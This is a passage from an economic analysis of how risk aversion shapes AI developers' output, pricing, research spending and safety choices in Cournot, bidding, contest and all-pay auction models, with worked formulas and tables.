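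Risk aversion has the same effect in this model as a unit cost that rises with output. In Aryal and Zincenko's model, each extra unit can cost a firm *λ* more than the one before. If two identical firms in this market maximize expected profit, their average output is (*a* − *m*)/(3 + *λ*), which is Sakai's formula with *λ* in place of *Rv*(1 − *r*²)*A*². A developer with *R* = 0.03125 therefore behaves as if each unit cost it 0.5 more than the last. Someone who saw only outputs could not tell whether the developer was risk-averse or had rising unit costs, for example because it was running short of cheap electricity.

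### How much less they sell

An *R* of 0.03125 is extreme for profits of this size. The developers earn about 425 each on average when *R* is zero, and a developer with an *R* of 0.03125 would sell an even chance of winning 425 or nothing for only 22. With an *R* of 0.005, it would sell the same chance for 116, which is still very cautious, but average output falls only about 3.6%, from 20 to 19.3.

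Bickel's lower estimates of risk tolerance, 4% to 20% of a company's market value, suggest roughly which values of *R* are realistic. If a developer is worth ten times its average annual profit of 425, *R* would be between about 0.0012 and 0.0059, and output would fall by 0.9% to 4.1%. Investors often value fast-growing AI companies at much more than ten times their profits, which would make the fall even smaller.

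*R* and *v* enter the formulas only as a product, so doubling the standard deviation of costs has the same effect on average output as multiplying *R* by four. With *R* = 0.005, output falls by 3.6% when the standard deviation is 10 and by 10.7% when it is 20. Risk aversion therefore matters most when developers know least about each other, for example when a new entrant may have found a much cheaper way of running its models.

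More rivals also increase the effect, because each one adds its own uncertainty. Sakai's model has two firms, but his method works for any number of firms whose costs are independent. With four developers and *R* = 0.005, each sells 5.4% less than it would if it cared only about average profit. The effect then levels off, and with ten developers it is about 5.5%.

### When only one developer is risk-averse

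Developers may well differ in their attitude to risk. Sakai assumes that both firms have the same *R*, but his method also works when developer 1 has *R* = 0.03125 and developer 2 cares only about average profit.

With independent costs, developer 2 still changes its output by half of any change in its own cost, so its output has a variance of 25. Developer 1's divisor is therefore 2 + 0.03125 × 25, or 2.78. Their average outputs satisfy both *x*₁ = (60 − *x*₂)/2.78 and *x*₂ = (60 − *x*₁)/2, which gives 13.15 for developer 1 and 23.42 for developer 2. On average, developer 1 sells 6.85 fewer units than it would if neither were risk-averse, and developer 2 sells 3.42 more, which is half of developer 1's reduction.

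| Who is risk-averse | 1's average output | 2's average output | Average price | 1's average profit | 2's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 425 | 425 |
| Both, *R* = 0.005 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 61.4 | 438 | 438 |
| Both, *R* = 0.03125 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.7 | 465 | 465 |
| Only 1, *R* = 0.005 | 18.5 | 20.8 | 60.8 | 408 | 456 |
| Only 1, *R* = 0.03125 | 13.2 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 331 | 574 |

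Fishelson (1988), in *Imperfect Competition Under Uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion for two firms that are unsure about demand or about their own costs. A risk-neutral rival replaces some, but never all, of the output that a risk-averse firm withholds, so total output falls. He found the same for one large firm competing with many small ones. If only the large firm or only the small firms are risk-averse, the other side cannot fully replace the withheld output.

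Rivals replace a larger share of the output a cautious developer withholds when there are more of them. In the linear market used here, one rival that maximizes expected profit replaces half of the withheld output, and three such rivals together replace three quarters. A single cautious developer among several such rivals would therefore mostly lose market share and have little effect on the total AI capacity on sale.

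In the table, both developers earn more on average if both are risk-averse than if neither is, because they restrict supply and customers pay more. But a developer earns even more if it is risk-neutral and its rival is risk-averse. If *R* can only be 0 or 0.03125, a developer with a risk-averse rival earns an average of 574 if it is risk-neutral and 465 if it is risk-averse. With a risk-neutral rival, it earns 425 if it is risk-neutral and 331 if it is risk-averse. Diversified shareholders who could choose their managers' attitude to risk would therefore pick managers who ignore it, even though the shareholders of both companies would be better off if all the managers were risk-averse.

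This argument, like the rest of the one-sided case, assumes that each developer knows how risk-averse its rival is. That is a strong assumption for companies that cannot see each other's costs. If developer 2 wrongly believed that developer 1 cared only about average profit, it would keep selling 20 units on average instead of selling more to offset developer 1's lower output. Developer 1, expecting this, would sell 14.4. Total output would be 34.4, almost as low as if both were risk-averse.

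### Uncertain demand and fixed costs

Developers are also unsure how much customers will pay. *Essays in Industrial Economics* (Asplund, 1996) gives a condition that covers both this uncertainty and uncertainty about costs. If profits are normally distributed, a risk-averse firm chooses its output so that the average profit from one more unit equals its degree of risk aversion times the covariance between its total profit and the profit from that unit. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. A firm that maximizes average profit, regardless of risk, would expand until the average profit from one more unit was zero.

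When demand is weak, a firm's total profit and its profit from an extra unit are both low, so the covariance between them is positive and the firm stops expanding sooner. It chooses an output that suits bad outcomes because that is when it most needs the money. An unexpectedly large output from a rival lowers the price and so hurts a developer just as weak demand does. In Sakai's game, the covariance equals the developer's own output times the variance of its rival's output, and substituting this into Asplund's condition gives Sakai's formula.

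Uncertainty about demand can easily matter more than uncertainty about a rival's cost. Suppose *R* is 0.005 and neither developer can predict *a*, which has a mean of 100 and the same standard deviation as each developer's cost, 10. Average output then falls by 16% instead of 3.6%. A surprise of 10 in demand moves the price by 10, but a surprise of 10 in the rival's cost changes the rival's output, and therefore the price, by less than 5. A developer that doesn't know its own unit cost when it orders capacity faces the same problem as one that doesn't know demand, since either mistake changes the profit on every unit it sells.

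If better forecasts cut the standard deviation of demand from 10 to 5, average output in this example rises from 16.8 to 18.6. Hviid (1989), in *Risk-Averse Duopolists and Voluntary Information Transmission*, found a similar pattern in a quantity game between two risk-averse firms with private information about demand. The firms produced more when their information was better and less when they thought the risk was greater. A developer with good data on its customers should therefore be willing to build more capacity than an equally cautious developer without it.

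Asplund's own numerical example also produces small effects. Two firms face a demand intercept that may lie anywhere between 1 and 1.5, and each has a risk tolerance about three times its average profit. Risk aversion lowers each firm's output from 0.417 to 0.411, or about 1.4%. The drop is about 2% with a single firm and under 1% with four. Adding competitors shrinks the effect here because all firms face the same demand risk, and each has less at stake when more firms divide the market. When costs were the only uncertainty, adding competitors enlarged the effect.

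Exponential utility assumes that a developer is equally cautious at every level of wealth, so a fixed cost has no effect on its output. This leaves out an effect that could matter for AI developers. Asplund shows that if firms become more cautious as they get poorer, a higher fixed cost makes them produce less when demand is uncertain. In his example with two such firms, raising the fixed cost by just over half lowers each firm's output from 0.390 to 0.387.

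Limited liability had the opposite effect in the earlier debt example, where owners who did not have to cover a loss chose to sell more. A large commitment to pay for compute could therefore raise or lower a developer's output, depending on who would bear the loss if revenue fell short.

Fixed costs also complicate the usual argument for investing early. A developer that pays for a more efficient data centre lowers its unit cost, which gives it a reason to sell more and may lead its rival to sell less. But Asplund points out that the payment also leaves a risk-averse firm poorer and so more cautious. When demand is uncertain, this caution can cancel the effect of the lower unit cost, so that the firm competes no more aggressively than before.

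Past profits work in the same way as fixed costs. Asplund considers two firms that compete twice, one risk-averse and the other not. The firm that is not risk-averse sells more in the first period than would maximise its profit in that period, because this cuts its rival's profit and makes the rival more cautious in the second. He suggests that this might even drive the rival out of the market, but does not solve that case. Debt would again reverse the incentive. In a 1994 model by Glazer that Asplund cites, indebted firms compete less aggressively at first, because a rival that has earned more has less net debt and less reason to take risks.

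Risk aversion can also change the number of competitors. A risk-averse firm needs extra profit to make entry worthwhile, which keeps some firms out. But risk-averse competitors also restrict output and keep prices higher, which makes entry more attractive. Either effect can be larger in Asplund's example. With a fixed cost of 0.173, the market supports two firms if they care only about average profit and one if they are risk-averse. With a fixed cost of 0.0626, it supports three firms that care only about average profit and four that are risk-averse. Each result holds only within a very narrow range of fixed costs, so neither shows what usually happens.

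All of these results concern firms that choose quantities. In *Risk-Averse Firms in Oligopoly* (a 1995 working paper, revised for publication in 2002), Asplund concludes that risk aversion unambiguously softens competition only when firms are uncertain about marginal cost. When demand is uncertain and firms set prices, risk aversion can make competition fiercer.

### Where the formulas break down

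A normal distribution has no limits, so Sakai's model allows negative costs and outputs. This hardly matters in the example with a mean cost of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The chance of a negative cost is about 3 in 100,000, and so is the chance that an expected-profit developer's formula gives a negative output. With a standard deviation of 20, each chance rises to about 2%.

Hurkens (2012), in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in “Linear” Cournot Models with Private Information About Costs*, quotes the usual defence, from a 1999 book by Xavier Vives, that a modeller can keep such cases rare by keeping the variance small. That helps little here, because risk aversion has a noticeable effect on output only when the variance or *R* is large. Sakai's own illustrations have this problem. In one, *R* is 10, the variance is 1 and *a* − *m* is 2. If the two costs are uncorrelated, his formula gives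 each firm a negative output about 7% of the time.

Assuming a normal distribution can also exaggerate the effect of risk aversion. Suppose each developer's cost is again exactly 30 or exactly 50, which keeps the mean at 40 and the variance at 100. With *R* = 0.005, solving the game directly gives an average output of 19.3, almost the same as Sakai's formula. With *R* = 0.03125, it gives 18.4, compared with 17.1 from the formula. At this level of caution, each developer plans almost entirely for a low-cost rival, whose cost can't be below 30. Even a developer with an unlimited dislike of risk would sell 18.3 on average, a fall of 8.3%. Under a normal distribution, there is always some chance of a rival with even lower costs, so output falls towards zero as *R* increases. The output of very cautious developers therefore depends mainly on the lowest cost they think a rival could have.

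Output can be zero even when costs have sensible limits. Suppose each developer's cost is 10 or 90 with equal probability, *a* is still 100, and both developers care only about average profit. The straight-line rule gives an output of 36.7 at the low cost and −3.3 at the high cost. In the correct equilibrium, a high-cost developer produces nothing and a low-cost one produces 36. Hurkens solves the general version, in which a firm stays out of the market if its cost is above a cutoff, and shows that two firms have only one equilibrium under mild conditions. The error in this example is small, but it grows with the number of firms that might be priced out.

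With three or more firms, there can be more than one equilibrium because the price cannot fall below zero. Hurkens gives an example that, rescaled to *a* = 100, has three firms whose costs are either 0, with probability 60%, or 100. High-cost firms sell nothing. Each low-cost firm sells 31.25 units in one equilibrium and 36.4 in another. In the second, the price drops to zero if all three firms turn out to have low costs. Extra output can't push the price any lower then, so a low-cost firm that expects other low-cost firms to sell 36.4 has less reason to limit its own output, and its best choice is also 36.4. Theory alone does not determine which equilibrium the firms will reach, and the two differ by about 16% in output, several times more than the effect of moderate risk aversion.

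If costs are correlated, as is likely in AI, a developer can use its own cost to help estimate its rival's. When *r* is 0.5, an expected-profit developer with a cost of 30 expects its rival's cost to be 35 instead of 40. It therefore expects its rival to sell 22 units instead of 20, and sells 24 itself instead of 25. Average output across all costs is still 20, because high-cost developers' increases offset low-cost developers' reductions.

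Correlation between costs raises the average output of risk-averse developers, because each can better predict the other's behaviour. With normally distributed costs and *R* = 0.03125, average output is 17.1 if costs are independent, 18.2 if *r* is 0.5 and 19.6 if *r* is 0.9. The effect depends on the correlation that the developers believe exists. If a developer thinks its rival pays the same price for chips, but the rival has secretly negotiated a large discount, the developer will feel safer than it should.

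Aryal and Zincenko handle correlation in a way that may fit AI better. In their model, each firm's unit cost has a common part that all firms can see, such as the effect of a change in technology, and an independent part that only the firm knows. The common part creates no uncertainty about rivals, so the *v* in Sakai's formula should include only the variance of the private part. If half of the variance of 100 came from chip and electricity prices that both developers could see, *v* would be 50, and with *R* = 0.005 average output would fall by 1.9% instead of 3.6%.

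## Working out prices and spending when one developer wins

A developer that bids for one large customer, or tries to be first with a new kind of system, gets all of the business or none of it. Its main risk is losing, and it can lower that risk by charging less or spending more on research. Risk aversion can therefore lower prices here, whereas it raised them in the quantity game, where a developer supplies part of the market and can lower its risk by supplying a little less. The effect of risk aversion on research spending is harder to predict.

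### Bidding for one customer

Suppose two developers each quote a price to a customer that will pay at most 1 and buys from whichever is cheaper. Each developer knows its own cost *c* but knows only that its rival's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The loser earns and pays nothing.

When developers maximise average profit, it is a Bayesian equilibrium for each to ask (1 + *c*)/2. If a developer's rival follows this rule, the rival's price is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, so a price *p* in that range wins with probability 2(1 − *p*). Average profit is then 2(1 − *p*)(*p* − *c*), which is highest at *p* = (1 + *c*)/2, so the rule is a best response to itself. The rule is the simplest case of a formula in *Stability Beyond Minty*, which notes that the game is equivalent to a first-price auction, where each bidder submits one bid and the winner pays what it bid.

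Now suppose both developers have a utility of profit to the power 1 − *γ*, where *γ* is 0 for an expected-profit firm and 0.5 for square-root utility. The same steps give

*p* = (1 − *γ* + *c*)/(2 − *γ*).

With square-root utility, a developer with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.60 instead of the 0.70 it would ask for if it were risk-neutral. If its rival still followed the risk-neutral rule, the lower price would raise the developer's chance of winning from 60% to 80% and reduce its average profit from 0.18 to 0.16. A risk-averse developer accepts the lower average profit for the better chance of winning. But its rival also lowers its price, which returns the developer's chance of winning to 60% and reduces its average profit to 0.12. The developer with the lower cost still wins, and the customer pays 0.56 on average instead of 0.67.

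Risk aversion has the same effect here as an extra competitor. An expected-profit developer with two rivals would ask (1 + 2*c*)/3, the same price that a developer with square-root utility asks when it has one rival. Someone who saw only the prices could not tell whether a developer was risk-averse or suspected that a third company was bidding.

The effect is smaller with exponential utility and moderate risk aversion. Suppose the customer will pay up to 100, costs lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and *R* is 0.02, so that a developer would sell an even chance of 100 or nothing for about 28. A developer with a cost of 40 then asks 67.0 instead of 70. The margin of 27.0 has a simple interpretation. If costs were public, the winner could charge just under its rival's cost. A winner with a cost of 40 would then earn anything from 0 to 60, and 27.0 is the certainty equivalent of that gamble. The same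 reasoning gives the price at any cost:

*p* = *c* + (1/*R*) ln[*R*(100 − *c*)/(1 − exp(−*R*(100 − *c*)))].

Undercutting removes all profit when two developers have the same cost and know it. Spulber (1995), in *Bertrand Competition When Rivals' Costs Are Unknown*, showed that when costs are private, firms price above cost and expect a positive profit, which also encourages new firms to enter.

In the example with costs from 0 to 1, secrecy does not soften price competition between developers that maximize expected profit. They charge 0.67 on average when costs are private. If costs were public, the lower-cost developer would charge the other's cost, which also averages 0.67. The comparison with equal costs is misleading because it suggests that secrecy raises prices. *Bertrand Under Uncertainty* reports that earlier research found no softening either, and that this remains true when firms'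 costs are correlated. It leaves open an exception for drastic innovations, which lower one firm's cost so far that its rivals no longer limit its price. With square-root utility, secrecy makes competition fiercer, lowering the average price from 0.67 to 0.56.

A developer with a new capability may not even know whether it has a competitor. *Bertrand Competition Under Uncertainty* finds that firms with the same cost also price above it when they don't know how many rivals they face. Suppose a developer has a cost of 30, its customer will pay up to 100, and there is an even chance that a rival exists. It can ask 100 and sell half the time, for an average profit of 35, so it will never ask less than 65, where a certain sale earns the same 35. Risk aversion again makes a low price more attractive. With square-root utility and no other wealth, the developer would go as low as 47.5, because it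 values a sure profit of 17.5 as much as an even chance of 70.

### When a developer does not know its own cost

Later papers cite Wambach's *Bertrand competition under cost uncertainty* (1999) for the opposite result, that risk-averse firms facing uncertain costs keep their prices above cost even though each could undercut the other. Uncertainty about a firm's own cost would explain this, because winning more business would then expose the firm to more risk. Secrecy about rivals' costs is unlikely to be the reason, since it led risk-averse developers to cut their prices in the examples above.

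In a new example, customers want 20 units in total, and two developers must set a price before they know the unit cost. That cost will be the same for both, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. If the developers cared only about expected profit, they would undercut each other until the price reached 40. Suppose instead that both are risk-averse, with *R* = 0.005, that costs are normally distributed, and that they share the market at a price of 45. Each sells 10 units for an average profit of 50, which it values at 25 because of the risk. By undercutting slightly, a developer could sell all 20 units and double its average profit to 100, but the variance of its profit would quadruple. It would then value its profit at 0, so it is better off not undercutting.

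In this example, any price from 42.5 to 47.5 is an equilibrium. More competitors don't necessarily remove the extra margin. With ten developers, the range is 40.5 to 45.5, so the price could still be well above cost.

Whether a risk-averse developer charges more or less therefore depends on whether it is more afraid of losing the sale or of having to serve the customer. A developer that sells flat-rate subscriptions without knowing how heavily customers will use them has a reason to charge more, while one that charges by usage and knows its cost per unit has a reason to charge less. Many real contracts probably involve both risks, and the net effect then depends on which is larger.

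### Research spending as a lottery

In a race to build a new system, unlike a bid for a customer, the loser also pays. Suppose two developers compete for a prize *V*, and each buys research at a cost of *c* per unit. If one buys *x* units and the other *y*, the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). An extra unit raises that probability by *y*/(*x* + *y*)², so a developer maximizing expected profit keeps buying until *V* times this increase equals *c*. When both developers have the same cost, each buys *V*/(4*c*). For a prize of 100 and a cost of 1, each buys 25 units, as in the earlier contest example.

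Sahm (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Prudence in Contests*, gives the corresponding condition for a developer with any concave utility function. With exponential utility, it leads to

*x* = tanh(*RV*/2)/(2*cR*),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that rises steadily from 0 towards 1. With *R* = 0.02, each developer buys 19.04 units instead of 25. Both developers earn more on average, 31 instead of 25, because each still wins half the time and spends less.

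The percentage fall in spending depends only on *RV*, which is the prize divided by the developer's risk tolerance, 1/*R*. The fall is 2% when the prize is half the risk tolerance, 8% when they are equal and 52% when the prize is four times as large. The earlier illustration for Anthropic used a risk tolerance of $250 billion. In a race for $100 billion, two developers with that tolerance would each spend 1.3% less than developers who maximize expected profit. In a race for $1 trillion, each would spend about $120 billion instead of $250 billion.

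The formula becomes implausible for very large prizes. Since tanh never exceeds 1, a developer will never spend more than half its risk tolerance, or 25 when *R* = 0.02, however large the prize. If the prize rose from 100 to 1,000, developers maximizing expected profit would raise their spending from 25 to 250, while risk-averse developers would raise theirs only from 19 to 25. Hansson's example showed the same flaw in exponential utility. A modeller who expects advanced AI to be worth many times a developer's current value should check the result against a utility function that allows for growing wealth.

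### Why caution usually means less research

Risk aversion has two opposing effects on research spending. A cautious developer wants to spend less because research is a gamble, but also wants to spend more because research lowers the chance of losing. Sahm describes these as a gambling effect and a self-protection effect.

We can find which effect is larger by looking at the last dollar spent on research. The developer spends it whether it wins or loses, so the utility it gives up is the average of what a dollar is worth after a win and after a loss. In return, it gets a slightly better chance of moving from the losing profit to the winning one. The value of that move depends on what a dollar is worth at every level of profit in between. With *R* = 0.02 and a prize of 100, a dollar is worth 7.4 times as much after a loss as after a win, but as profit rises from the losing level, this value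 drops quickly at first and then levels off. Its average over the whole range is therefore 76% of the average of the two ends. The developer buys 76% as much research as an expected-profit firm, or 19 instead of 25.

Economists call a utility function *prudent* if the value of an extra dollar falls more and more slowly as wealth rises. According to Sahm, Nicolas Treich proved in 2010 that risk aversion lowers spending in a contest between identical players if they are also prudent. With two players, prudence is also necessary for this result. Exponential and square-root utility are prudent. Quadratic utility is not, and Sahm gives an example in which a risk-averse player with quadratic utility spends exactly as much as an opponent that cares only about its average payoff.

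The mean-variance objective, which stood in for exponential utility in the quantity game, gives the wrong answer here. When two developers are equally likely to win, a small change in the odds has almost no effect on the variance of profit, so a mean-variance developer would buy 25 units at any *R* low enough for it to enter. A modeller using this objective would conclude that risk aversion has no effect on the race.

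Uncertainty about the size of the prize lowers risk-averse developers' spending further. If the prize is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150, developers that maximize expected profit still buy 25 units each, but developers with *R* = 0.02 buy 16.4 instead of 19.0. *Risky Rents* (Guigou, Lovat and Treich, 2017) finds that players competing for shares of a risky prize generally spend less when the prize is riskier or when they are more risk-averse. For AI developers with diversified shareholders, uncertainty about the size of the prize may matter more than uncertainty about who wins.

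A single cautious developer can slow a research contest more than it could restrict supply in the quantity game. If developer 1 has *R* = 0.02 and developer 2 cares only about average profit, developer 1 buys 15.8 units of research, developer 2 buys 23.9, and developer 2 wins 60% of the time. In the quantity game, the less cautious developer replaced half of the output its rival withheld, but here it buys slightly less than the 25 units it would buy against a rival that was also risk-neutral, because it doesn't need to spend as much to stay ahead. Total research is 39.7 units, compared with 50 if neither developer is risk-averse and 38.1 if both are.

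This calculation assumes that each developer knows the other's attitude to risk, and it depends on the type of utility function. Sahm notes that earlier research showed the less risk-averse player spends more and wins more often under constant absolute or constant relative risk aversion. He extends the result to other utility functions in which the more risk-averse player is also sufficiently prudent, but does not determine exactly how far it holds.

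### When research costs are private

Now suppose that neither developer knows the other's research cost. Fey (2008), in *Rent-seeking contests with incomplete information*, is an early study of this problem. "Rent-seeking", a term from the study of lobbying, means spending to capture a prize. *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* lists Fey's paper among those that assume players' marginal costs are independent and continuously distributed. According to Guo, Xu and Zhang (2018), in *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games*, Fey proved that a two-player contest has an equilibrium in which both players follow the same rule, and Ewerhart later proved that a broad class of contests has only one equilibrium. These results apply to players who maximise their average payoff.

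Suppose the prize is 100 and each developer's cost per unit of research is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If both care only about average profit, a low-cost developer buys 23.6 units and a high-cost one buys 11.8, so each spends 23.6. Averaged over the rival's two possible costs, the low-cost developer wins about 58% of the time and the high-cost developer about 42%.

A risk-averse developer needs a slightly different calculation. Let *P* be its chance of winning, averaged over its rival's possible costs, and let *k* be 1 − exp(−*RV*). It keeps buying research until the increase in *P* from one more unit equals

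*cR*(1 − *kP*)/*k*.

For an expected-profit developer, this increase would equal *c*/*V*. Writing the condition once for each cost gives two equations, which a computer can solve for the two amounts of research. The results are new calculations. The table also shows the price that a developer with a cost of 40 would ask for the customer worth 100, so readers can compare the two kinds of competition at the same *R*.

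| *R* | Price asked | Research, both costs known to be 1 | Research, private cost of 1 | Research, private cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 25.0 | 23.6 | 11.8 |
| 0.005 | 69.3 | 24.5 | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| 0.01 | 68.5 | 23.1 | 23.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.02 | 67.0 | 19.0 | 20.6 | 7.1 |

At *R* = 0.02, the high-cost developer cuts its research by 40% and the low-cost developer by 13%. The high-cost developer cuts more because it will probably lose the race and still have to pay for its research, and money matters most to it when it loses. As a result, the low-cost developer's chance of beating a high-cost rival rises from 67% to 74%.

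At *R* = 0.005, the low-cost developer buys slightly more research than it would if it ignored risk. The variance of profit is greatest when a developer has an even chance of winning, so spending more makes profit more predictable for the favourite and less predictable for a developer that is likely to lose. This effect raises the favourite's spending when risk aversion is mild, but as *R* rises, prudence becomes more important and even the favourite cuts back.

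Mild risk aversion would therefore do little to slow the race. Its main effect is to widen the gap between developers with cheap research and those with expensive research. At *R* = 0.005, average research per developer falls by 2%, from 17.7 to 17.4 units, while at *R* = 0.02 it falls by 22%.

A model with more possible costs, several rounds or correlated costs usually has no exact solution. In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) train neural networks to play such games against copies of themselves, then check how much a player could gain by deviating from the learned strategies. They found approximate equilibria for risk-averse players in sequential auctions, elimination contests and a game in which firms set prices one after another. The check matters because this kind of learning can cycle without reaching an equilibrium.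 *Stability Beyond Minty* shows that a standard condition for ruling out such cycling fails in the price game with private costs, even very close to the equilibrium.

### When the most research always wins

In the contests described so far, a developer could outspend its rival and still lose. In some models of AI races, including *Racing to the precipice*, luck plays no part in who wins. Economists call such a contest an *all-pay auction*, because every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder takes the prize.

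The change matters more when developers are risk-averse. Suppose the chance of winning is *x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ), where *m* measures decisiveness. In the lottery above, *m* is 1, and as it rises the larger spender becomes more certain to win. Two expected-profit developers with equal, known costs each buy 25*m* units, and they can sustain this until *m* reaches 2, when their average profit falls to zero. Risk-averse developers with *R* = 0.02 would each buy 19.04*m* units. But once *m* exceeds about 1.5, each would rather stay out than spend that much on an even chance of winning, so no fixed and equal level of spending is stable.

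In an all-pay auction with equal, known costs, each developer has to choose its spending unpredictably, since a rival that knew the amount could win by spending slightly more. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1, developers that maximize expected profit choose at random between 0 and 100 and spend 50 on average. Risk-averse developers with *R* = 0.02 spend 34 on average. When costs are private, developers don't need to choose at random, because a rival that doesn't know a developer's cost can't predict its spending.

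*All-pay auctions with risk-averse players* (Fibich, Gavious and Sela, 2006) solves a version with private information. Each player knows what the prize is worth to itself but not to the others, and each unit of effort costs every player the same. The paper proves that risk aversion makes players with the lowest values bid less and players with the highest values bid more. Players with low values will almost certainly lose, so their bids are close to a sure loss, while players with high values expect to win and bid more to reduce the risk of losing a valuable prize.

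In their two-player example, the prize's value to each player is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A player who maximizes expected profit and has value *v* bids *v*²/2. If players are instead slightly risk-averse, with utility equal to profit minus *ε* times profit squared for a small *ε*, the bid changes by about *ε*(*v*⁴/2 − *v*³/3). Players with values below two thirds therefore bid less, and those with values above it bid more. With *ε* = 0.25, a player with a value of 0.4 lowers its bid by about 3%, and one with a value of 1 raises its bid by about 8%. Total bids rise by 2.5% on average, but they would fall if most players had values near the top of the range.

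The pattern is similar when risk aversion is modeled in other ways. In *Auctioning risk*, where players dislike variance, those with high values again bid more and those with low values bid less. When only one of two players dislikes variance, that player always bids more than the other would with the same value. *Heterogeneous risk/loss aversion in complete information all-pay auctions* finds that more risk-averse players can bid higher and win more often even when everyone knows the values. But in the lottery contest, the more cautious of two otherwise identical developers spent less and usually lost. Whether a cautious developer falls behind or pulls ahead can therefore depend on how decisively research spending determines the winner.

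### Turning values into costs

These results apply directly to AI developers with different costs if the developers maximize expected profit. A developer with a cost of 2 and a prize of 100 earns 100 − 2*x* if it wins and −2*x* if it loses. Dividing by 2 gives 50 − *x* and −*x*, the profits of a developer with a cost of 1 and a prize of 50. Halving every profit doesn't change which *x* has the highest average profit, so both developers choose the same *x*.

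Halving a developer's possible gains and losses also halves its risk, which matters when developers are risk-averse. If the high-cost developer buys 10 units, it either gains 80 or loses 20. The developer with the smaller prize either gains 40 or loses 10, so at the same *R* it is less worried by the gamble. The two would behave alike only if the developer with the smaller prize had twice the *R*. Treating a difference in cost as a difference in value therefore makes high-cost developers look bolder than they are.

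A new calculation shows the size of the error. Two developers compete for a prize of 100 in an all-pay auction, and each one's cost per unit is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2. For comparison, the last column shows the case where each developer has a cost of 1 and a prize of 100 divided by their original cost.

| Cost per unit | Research, expected profit | Research, *R* = 0.02 | Research, *R* = 0.02, costs treated as values |
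|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 69.3 | 77.5 | 82 |
| 1.25 | 47.0 | 34.1 | 40 |
| 1.50 | 28.8 | 16.5 | 21 |
| 1.75 | 13.4 | 6.5 | 9 |

With private costs, risk aversion still makes the strongest developers (those with a cost below about 1.05) spend more, but everyone else spends less. Average research falls by 27%, from 30.7 to 22.5 units. The winner's average research also falls, from 42.1 to 33.2 units, because even the lower-cost developer of the two usually has a cost above 1.05. Risk aversion would therefore slow this race on average, but occasionally make the leader faster. With *R* = 0.005, developers with a cost below about 1.08 spend more, and average research falls by 7%.

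These figures assume that both developers are equally risk-averse and that neither stays out. *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (Kesselheim and Kodric, 2018) describes an all-pay auction in which two bidders compete and a third, for whom the prize is worth far more, stays out. With any bid, the third bidder might lose and still have to pay, and it dislikes that possibility more than it values the likely win. The prize then goes to someone who values it much less, and there is no limit to how much value the auction can waste this way. In a first-price auction, where losers pay nothing, risk aversion at most doubles the guaranteed limit on the waste.

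In an AI race, the missing bidder could be the company best able to use the technology. But the example is deliberately extreme, and it depends on how the bidder measures risk. When Kesselheim and Kodric assume instead that bidders subtract a penalty for the standard deviation of their payoff, the waste in an all-pay auction has a limit again.

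## Adding spending on safety

Whether risk aversion makes a developer safer depends on whether safety slows it down or costs money, and on how much of the loss from a disaster it would bear. Risk aversion usually makes a developer more careful if safety only slows it down. But if safety costs money, a risk-averse developer may spend less on it than one that cares only about average profit, because that money is lost even if a disaster still happens.

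### Safety that costs performance

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two players each have a capability *x*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system works without a disaster if it wins. Safety slows the player down, so its performance *p* is *x* − *s*. Player 1 wins with probability

exp(*mp*₁)/[exp(*mp*₁) + exp(*mp*₂)],

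where *m* is decisiveness. When *m* is 10, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 73% chance of winning.

As in *Racing to the precipice*, a player receives 1 for a safe win, 1 − *e* for a rival's safe win and 0 for a disaster. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The players are states that maximise their expected payoff, but the mathematics also applies to companies. For a company, an *e* of 0.5 could mean that the runner-up keeps a business worth half as much as the winner's.

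The trade-off is easiest to see when both players have the same capability. A little extra safety helps a player only if it wins, which happens half the time, so each unit of safety is worth 1/2. But giving up a unit of performance lowers its chance of winning at a rate of *m*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*. The two sides balance when 1/2 = *mes*/4, so each player chooses

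*s* = 2/(*me*).

With *m* = 10 and *e* = 0.5, safety is 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster.

When capabilities vary and no player knows even its own, the same reasoning applies, but the effect of performance on the chance of winning has to be averaged over all possible capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that each player chooses

*s* = *μ*/(2*e*[*F*(*μ*) − *F*(0)]),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here *F*(*c*) is the probability that a player's capability plus a random term for luck is less than *c*. The luck term is small when *m* is large. The expression [*F*(*μ*) − *F*(0)]/*μ* replaces the *m*/4 of the simple case.

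In the main example, *μ* is 1.44 and *e* is 0.9. By this formula, safety is 0.99 when *m* is 5, 0.89 when *m* is 10, and 0.8 when luck plays no part. Players take more risks in a more decisive race because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

When each player knows its own capability but not its rival's, the paper gives

*s*(*x*) = [the integral of *F*(*c*)ᵉ from −∞ to *x*]/*F*(*x*)ᵉ,

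again with a maximum of 1. If luck plays no part, this reduces to *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). A more capable player is safer because it can afford to give up some of its probable lead.

This private-information formula seems to be exact only when luck plays no part. If both players are certain to have the same capability, it makes no difference whether each knows its own, so this formula and the no-information formula should give the same answer. With *m* = 10 and *e* = 1, the no-information formula and a direct solution both give 0.2, but the private-information formula gives 0.14. It treats a player's luck as part of the capability the player bases its choice on, although no player can know its luck in advance. Its predictions for races of moderate decisiveness are therefore approximate.

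### What risk aversion changes

Suppose the three payoffs are sums of money, and a developer has a concave utility function *u*. We can always rescale utility so that *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. The payoffs for a safe win and a disaster then stay the same, and only the payoff for losing changes, from 1 − *e* to *u*(1 − *e*). A risk-averse developer therefore behaves exactly like an expected-payoff developer whose enmity is

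*e*′ = 1 − *u*(1 − *e*).

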